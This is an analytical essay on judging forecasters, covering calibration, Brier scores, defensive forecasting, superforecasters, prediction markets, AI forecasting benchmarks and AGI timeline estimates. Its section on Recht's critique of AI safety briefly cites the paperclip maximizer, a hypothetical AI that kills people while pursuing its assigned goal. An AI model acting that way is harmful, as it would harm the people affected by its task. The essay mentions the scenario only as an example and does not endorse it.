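Like Ann with her constant 60%, the forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but has no idea when it will rain. The hedger is less well calibrated but far more useful. Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be tested by the Brier score and not by calibration alone, and the table supports this. The bookkeeper separates rainy days from dry ones perfectly but labels them backwards, so anyone who noticed could reverse the worst forecasts in the table and make them the best.

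Calibration still has some value to people who act on forecasts. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2025) proves that it amounts to a guarantee of no regret for all of them whose gains and losses are bounded. Say that carrying an umbrella is a loss of 0.4 and getting wet is a loss of 1. If you trust the constant 50% forecast, you carry the umbrella every day and lose 0.4 a day. Given only that forecast, you couldn't have done better, since you would have lost 0.5 a day on average by leaving it at home. But a neighbor who follows the forecaster who knows the pattern carries an umbrella only on rainy days and loses 0.2 a day on average.

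The bookkeeper can also get a good Brier score if it may record one more fact, whether it rained yesterday. Neither pair of authors works through this extension, but anyone can check it by hand. It uses three test functions: the constant 1, the forecast p, and x, which is 1 if it rained yesterday and 0 if it didn't. If the bookkeeper starts after a dry day and applies the rule above to the alternating weather, its forecasts are wrong on days 2, 3 and 5, and then right every day for as long as the pattern lasts. After 100 days its Brier score is 0.03.

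Nobody in this example noticed that the weather alternates. A forecaster can therefore get a Brier score far below 0.25 without spotting the pattern, but only if there is a pattern and somebody chose to record yesterday's weather rather than something unrelated.

This makes the sweeping inference invalid for the Brier score. If a forecaster does much better over many rounds than always forecasting the overall frequency would have done, the forecasts contained information about the outcomes. The comparison is needed because low scores, which are better, are easy to get when events are rare. Where it rains on 1% of days, always saying 1% scores 0.0099. A good score doesn't show that the forecaster understands why it rains, or that the pattern will continue. Recht's argument in *Calibrated Games* therefore succeeds against its target, the belief that good forecasting takes "deep knowledge of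 how the world works."

### Recht's own qualifications

Recht has already accepted most of this objection. In their paper, he and Perdomo write that forecasts with low regret are "only as good as the baseline they are compared to," and that nobody can guarantee in advance that the baseline will fit the data. They also say that calibrated forecasts can be essentially useless for making decisions. In *Arbitrary Geometry* (2026), another post from the seminar, Recht doubts that regret against an adversary is a useful concept on its own. Regret compares a player who can change strategy at will with one who sees the whole future but has to make the same move every time, a comparison he calls "a weird setup."

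*Calibrated Games*, written for a wider audience, is less careful. It says that a defensive forecaster "will do well in fantasy sports, weather prediction, and election forecasting" if the metrics are fixed in advance. "Well" can only mean scoring well on those metrics, which may set a low standard.

Because the result covers only metrics fixed in advance, the judge can also defend against such forecasts by choosing new tests afterwards. For example, checking the constant 50% forecasts on odd-numbered days alone would show that it rained on all of them. But the judge has to do this sparingly, because a long enough search through past data will turn up a test that even an excellent forecaster fails.

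### How many rounds it takes

Defensive forecasting works by correcting past errors, so the outcomes have to arrive before the next forecasts are due. Daily rain forecasts are ideal, but when fifty state election forecasts all resolve on the same night, the forecaster has no errors to correct until the night is over. The bound M/√T also shrinks slowly. With M = 1 and one presidential election every four years, bringing it down to 0.1 takes 100 elections, or 400 years.

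That bound is a worst case, and a forecaster who only has to match a small group of experts can do much better. Perdomo and Recht show how someone who sees the forecasts of N experts before each round can keep their own Brier score over T rounds within ln N/(2T) of the best expert's. With 100 experts and 100 questions, the gap is at most 0.023. A person with no knowledge of the subject could therefore finish close to the top of a contest by reading everyone else's forecasts and tracking their scores. The information in that person's forecasts would have come from the experts.

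For presidential elections, this guarantee is too loose to be much use. With two experts and 15 elections, or 60 years, the permitted gap is again about 0.023. If favorites win 75% of the time, a forecaster who always says 75% beats one who always says 60% by an average of 0.15², or 0.0225. The bookkeeper could therefore do as badly as the worse forecaster and still meet the guarantee. So the theorem is no reason to suspect election forecasters in particular of bookkeeping, since they get too few results to benefit from it. The theorem applies far better to people who answer hundreds of short-term questions.

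Foster and Hart (2025) show that which of two experts has more expertise can depend on the scoring rule used to measure it. Good calibration under the Brier score carries over to every other bounded scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, but better refinement may not. They construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom does at least as well as the other under the Brier score but worse under another rule of this kind.

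### Meehl's clinicians

In his paper on Meehl, Recht makes a related argument about judging people by averages. He calls Meehl's 1954 comparison of clinicians with statistical rules "a rigged game." Suppose we group people with identical recorded data, and the outcome happens to a fraction q of them. The clinician and the rule must both work from that data, so each has to give everyone in the group a single forecast p, and the average squared error is again (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only better data can reduce the second term. The first is zero when p = q, so the best possible forecast is the group's rate, which an actuary estimates by counting. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because once people agree on the measure, it determines the best procedure.

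The evidence supports him. He cites William Grove and colleagues' 2000 meta-analysis of 136 predictions, in which mechanical rules did better than clinicians by about five percentage points or more in 46% of cases and roughly tied with them in 48%. Clinicians did substantially better in less than 6%.

But Recht's "almost by definition" is a little strong. The algebra gives the best forecast for people whose outcomes are already known, while an actuary has to estimate the rate for new people from earlier ones. Recht himself warns that such rates become outdated, and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades after they stop working. The algebra alone therefore doesn't show that actuaries beat clinicians in practice, and the studies were needed to establish that.

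We can still learn something from counting. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois parolees on 21 yes-or-no factors and added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points in their favor, one (1.5%) committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men (76%) with fewer than five.

Meehl anticipated clinicians' objection that they can notice facts a statistical table leaves out. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A person would notice this and lower the forecast to nearly zero. Meehl accepted that people can notice such things, but he proposed recording each time a clinician says "this one is different" and counting how often the clinician is right. The exceptions that call for judgment are rare and unlike one another, so this record grows slowly.

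## Superforecasters, prediction markets and dates for AGI

In *Calibrated Games* (April 10, 2026), Recht comments on people known for their forecasts. He writes that good predictors "get clout" and can win money in markets, and that "predictions from soothsayers are reassuring even if they're consistently wrong." Applying his argument about bookkeeping to Tetlock's superforecasters or to AGI dates extends it beyond that post.

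*The Banal Evil of AI Safety* (Recht, August 2025) criticizes AI safety developers for focusing on catastrophe and neglecting other harms. Recht accuses OpenAI of adopting "science fiction talk" from the Bay Area's effective altruists and rationalists, overlapping movements in which many people worry that AI will destroy humanity. One of his examples is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that is told to make paperclips and kills people in the process. He calls the developers' blindness to what harm might mean "unforgivable." This criticism is no reason to raise or lower the odds of catastrophe, because someone could agree with it and still think catastrophe fairly likely.

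### The Good Judgment Project

The best-known evidence that some people forecast better than others comes from a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won it. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, by AI Impacts, reports that the project recruited thousands of volunteers online, 83% of them men and 57% with postgraduate training. Each year the project picked the top 2%, called them superforecasters, and put them on teams with special forums for the next year.

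The top 2% of forecasters will always include some who were lucky. If 3,000 volunteers guessed at random, 60 would finish in the top 2%, and the next year they would be average. So only the later scores can show skill, and those scores also reflect the teams and the forums. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared prediction markets with polls, in which forecasters state their probabilities. The two were equally good at identifying elite forecasters, and the elite's advantage held in both, which would be unlikely if it came only from luck.

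The project's official forecasts weren't any one person's. Tetlock's team combined the volunteers' probabilities and then "extremized" the result, meaning that they pushed it away from 50%. If several people each reach 70% from different evidence, together they have grounds for saying more than 70%. A common formula turns the combined probability p into

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

With a = 2, 70% becomes 84%. Anyone can choose a by checking which value would have worked best on earlier questions. This is bookkeeping in Recht's sense, since it needs no knowledge of the subject. But extremizing can only help if the volunteers already had some information, and it worsens the score of a crowd that knows nothing.

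According to passages from Tetlock's book quoted in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"*, the project beat the official control group by 60% in its first year and 78% in its second. It also beat teams from universities including Michigan and MIT by 30% to 70%, and IARPA dropped those teams after two years. The tournament used the Brier score, so these are presumably percentage reductions in that score, and their absolute size depends on how badly the others did. A 60% reduction could take a score from 0.20 to 0.08 or from 0.02 to 0.008. Slate Star Codex wonders what the losing teams were doing, since asking people to predict things and seeing what happened seems the most obvious tactic.

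The claim that superforecasters were "30% better" than intelligence analysts with access to secret data rests on a different comparison. The Washington Post columnist David Ignatius published the claim on November 1, 2013. If he was using that season's questions, they had been open for three months at most. The figure also compares people selected for past success with the average analyst, so it doesn't show that amateurs could beat the best analysts.

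Bookkeeping alone probably couldn't have produced the project's results. A defensive forecaster needs the outcome of one question before answering the next, and the tournament's questions differed from one another and often stayed open for months. AI Impacts also gives a range of 10% to 90% for the probabilities of the events IARPA asked about, so forecasters couldn't have earned low scores just by saying 1% to a long list of rare events. An individual volunteer could have done well by copying teammates, but the project as a whole had nobody better to copy. Its forecasts must have contained information about world events some months ahead. The scores don't show how the forecasters got this information or whether they understood the causes.

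### Superforecasters, AI systems and market prices

ForecastBench, a running benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares people and AI systems. It reports results as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as

(1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

Always saying 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. In the post, superforecasters score 70.6%. A preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 and an ensemble from the company CassiAI share the best AI result, 67.9%. The equivalent Brier scores are roughly 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.103 for the two AI systems. That gap of 0.017 is small compared with how far both scores are from 0.25, the Brier score for always saying 50%.

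Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the rest, called dataset questions, come from regularly updated data series. An entrant can score well on the market questions by copying the current price. *The copier line* uses the benchmark's code to calculate how well. ForecastBench measures the difficulty of a market question by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due, then scores each entrant relative to that.

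| Forecaster | Questions | Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | Any | 0.25 | 50% |
| Copies the market price | Market | 0.077 | 72.3% |
| Superforecasters | Market | 0.060 | 75.6% |

Copying the market therefore gets an entrant most of the way from the score for always answering 50% to the superforecasters' score, without any knowledge of the subject. This is the strongest support for Recht in these results. All of the expertise behind a score of 0.077 on the market questions comes from the traders.

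The superforecasters did beat the price, by 0.0173, but on only 57 resolved market questions. Suppose the market gave an event 90%, a superforecaster gave it 60%, and it didn't happen. The squared errors are 0.81 and 0.36, and averaged over 57 questions, that difference adds 0.008 to the superforecaster's lead, almost half of the whole margin. The overall ranking depends heavily on such cases, because ForecastBench gives the 57 market questions the same total weight as the superforecasters' 521 dataset questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a dataset question.

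An actuary should do well on dataset questions, since past values of a series give frequencies to count. But forecasters can't correct errors during a round if every forecast is due before the outcomes arrive. AI developers can adjust their systems between rounds, and the name of CassiAI's entry, "ensemble_2_crowdadj," suggests an adjustment based on a crowd's forecasts.

Astral Codex Ten expected that within a year or two, AI forecasters would either level off at or slightly above the best humans or become far better. Leveling off would suggest that there is a limit to how predictable world events are, while becoming far better would mean that superforecasters have been missing a lot of usable information.

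### What the markets are good for

It is harder to make money in a prediction market through bookkeeping than to achieve good calibration that way, because a trader has to beat the price. If a contract that pays $1 costs m dollars and the event's true probability is p, buying it earns p − m dollars on average, before fees. Someone who copies the price as their forecast believes that p = m, so they have no reason to trade.

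A trader can still make money from bookkeeping alone if prices are consistently wrong. If contracts trading at 10 cents pay out $1 only 5% of the time, a trader who sells them makes an average of 5 cents per contract without knowing anything about the events. But other traders can keep the same records, and their selling would push the price down.

Luck is a better reason than cooking the books to be unimpressed by somebody's winnings. If 10,000 traders each make ten even-odds bets at random, about ten of them will win every bet, and those are the ones people hear about. Recht's warning about "prediction market prowess" is sound advice for judging a single winner, but cooking the books is less likely than he suggests.

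Being good at forecasting doesn't make it useful either. One trader ranked first for about a year on the forecasting site Manifold and made a five-figure sum on real-money markets, but argues in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that forecasting hasn't proved very useful and that effective altruists should stop paying for it. The trader admits that they would gain status from the opposite conclusion, which makes the argument more credible than the usual complaint from outsiders.

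Asterisk examined trading on Kalshi and Polymarket, two of the largest exchanges, and counted 2,821 markets on risks such as a Pakistani strike on India, a US bank failure or a measles outbreak of at least 10,000 cases. These markets had $3.8 billion in volume, an average of about $1.35 million each. Asterisk calls this the one area where what bettors want to bet on and what readers want to know seem to be in balance. These markets benefit the public, and they cover the same kind of risk as IARPA's tournaments. But calling this the only such area is also a concession to Recht, because in other markets bettors' interests don't match readers' as well.

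Prices are also less reliable where few people trade. *Crowd Prediction Systems* compared two market designs, one that matches traders' orders with each other and one in which an automated market maker always offers a price. The automated version was more accurate, especially on questions with little activity. A price looks equally precise on a busy election contract and an obscure one, which is the false precision that Recht complains about.

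Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, told *60 Minutes* that his exchange is "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now." In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski found that Good Judgment's professional superforecasters did better than Polymarket on central bank decisions. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells those forecasts, so both Coplan and Karvetski have a commercial interest in their claims. Central bank decisions are also close to ideal for a forecaster, since they happen several times a year and have only a few possible outcomes.

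### A 65% chance of AGI

AGI forecasts have none of those advantages. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives "Minimal AGI" a more than 50% chance of arriving before 2028, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Applied to this forecast, Recht's argument raises the questions of what would count as Minimal AGI, which earlier cases resemble it, and whether Legg could learn from his mistakes in time.

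People who publish AGI dates don't agree on what they are predicting. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* reports that Anthropic expects what it calls "powerful AI." *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) gathers estimates from the forecasting site Metaculus and from a 2023 survey of 1,714 AI researchers, the largest such survey so far. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* quote another definition, based on jobs.

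| Event | Forecast |
|---|---|
| "Minimal AGI" (Legg) | 65% before 2028 |
| AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines (Anthropic) | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| "Weakly general AI" (Metaculus) | February 2028 |
| AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs (Astral Codex Ten) | 25% by 2027 |
| Machines able to do all tasks (researchers) | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| All occupations fully automatable (researchers) | 50% by 2116 |

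The dates in the last two rows come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. That gap is very hard to defend, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The wording of the question apparently changed the answer by more than most disagreements about technology do.

Anthropic's forecast has the earliest date. Its criterion is more definite than most, but if a system reached Nobel level in mathematics and not in biology, people could easily disagree about whether the forecast had come true. Anyone betting on it would first have to agree on who judges the outcome.

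Recht accepts that comparable cases can sometimes inform a prediction. His paper on Meehl quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1942 that a particular delinquent is either 100% certain to reoffend or 100% certain to go straight, whatever the frequencies in the population. Recht agrees that cases are unique but thinks it "too strong" to conclude that we can never infer anything from the class a case belongs to. By that standard, the fact that AGI can arrive for the first time only once doesn't rule out a forecast, but it is hard to choose which class of cases to compare it with.

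One candidate reference class is past predictions of great AI breakthroughs. In his review of Recht's book, Kun says the computational utopia predicted by academics in the 1960s and '70s never came close to happening. He also says "AI barons" have repeatedly announced that AGI was six months away. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* adds that Elon Musk predicted full self-driving within about a year nearly every year from 2015 to 2025. This class suggests a long wait for AGI. Another candidate is measured progress on AI tasks, which has recently been fast and suggests a much earlier date. A forecaster can't determine from either record how much weight to give it.

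The worst of the problems is the lack of feedback. Legg gives Minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If it does, he will have given that outcome 0.65/0.35 = 1.9 times the probability that a rival with a forecast of 35% gave it. If it doesn't, the rival gains by the same ratio. Either way, we will have learned very little about which of them to trust.

A forecast spread over many years is easier to test. Suppose one person gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in any given year and another gives it 10%. Each year without AGI is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely on the slower forecast, so after eight such years the evidence against the faster one is about 26 to 1. Time can therefore discredit a very short timeline, but it takes most of a decade, and people will have made decisions based on that timeline long before then. If AGI does arrive, the series ends with its first success. Neither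 a defensive forecaster nor a human one can correct its errors under those conditions.

### Deciding anyway

The obvious reply is that governments and companies have to plan on some assumption about when AGI will arrive, even if they refuse to name a date. A government that makes no preparations is acting as if AGI were unlikely to come soon.

This is right, but planners often need much less than a precise probability. For example, a program might cost $1 billion and prevent $20 billion of damage if AGI arrived before 2028. It would pay for itself on average if the chance of that were above 5%, so people who believe 10%, 25% and 65% could all support it. If the program cost $8 billion, the threshold would be 40%, and the decision would depend on whether to believe Legg or someone who believes 25%. Nobody has a forecasting record that could settle that. Planners would also have to agree on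 the $20 billion damage estimate, which may be harder than agreeing on the date.

Forecasters can do better with milestones on the way to AGI, because some arrive soon enough for the forecasts to be scored. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses a measure from the research organization METR of how long a software task AI can complete, based on the time the task takes a human. In an update written after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the group, already known for short timelines, said that coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months.

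Its update also shows how much judgment goes into the dates. One of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had thought that AI would have to complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability before it could automate coding. Impressed by the new model, he cut this to one year. If task lengths double every 4.5 months, as his colleague Eli Lifland estimated, that change alone brings the date forward by about seven months (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings). Nobody can check the one-year requirement until coding has been automated, although METR can check the doubling time every few months.

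Superforecasters have no special authority on when AGI will arrive. Another comment under *The case for AGI by 2030* gives little weight to their 2022 AI estimates, because the estimates predate ChatGPT, relied on forecasts of computing power that turned out very wrong, and came from people selected for predicting near-term political events. The last reason would apply to newer estimates too, since a record of predicting elections and wars a few months ahead is evidence only of skill at that kind of forecast.

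Success at forecasting milestones may not carry over to forecasting AGI either. In Recht's account of computer chess, as Kun retells it, attempts to model a human player's expertise failed to produce a champion. Programs succeeded by searching through possible moves, playing themselves and using a great deal of computing power, which has little to do with how people think about chess. Someone could have predicted the exact date of the first computer champion and still been wrong about what it meant for other kinds of thinking. Coding differs from chess, though, because AI that writes software can speed up the development of AI.

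None of these doubts is evidence that AGI is far away. If Legg's 65% has no good basis, neither does 5% or the researchers' 2116. The years of failed promises about self-driving cars are a reason to discount Musk's dates, but they provide almost no information about how hard the remaining technical problems are. Someone who fully accepts Recht's argument should be less certain in both directions and should take seriously the possibility that AGI arrives before 2028.
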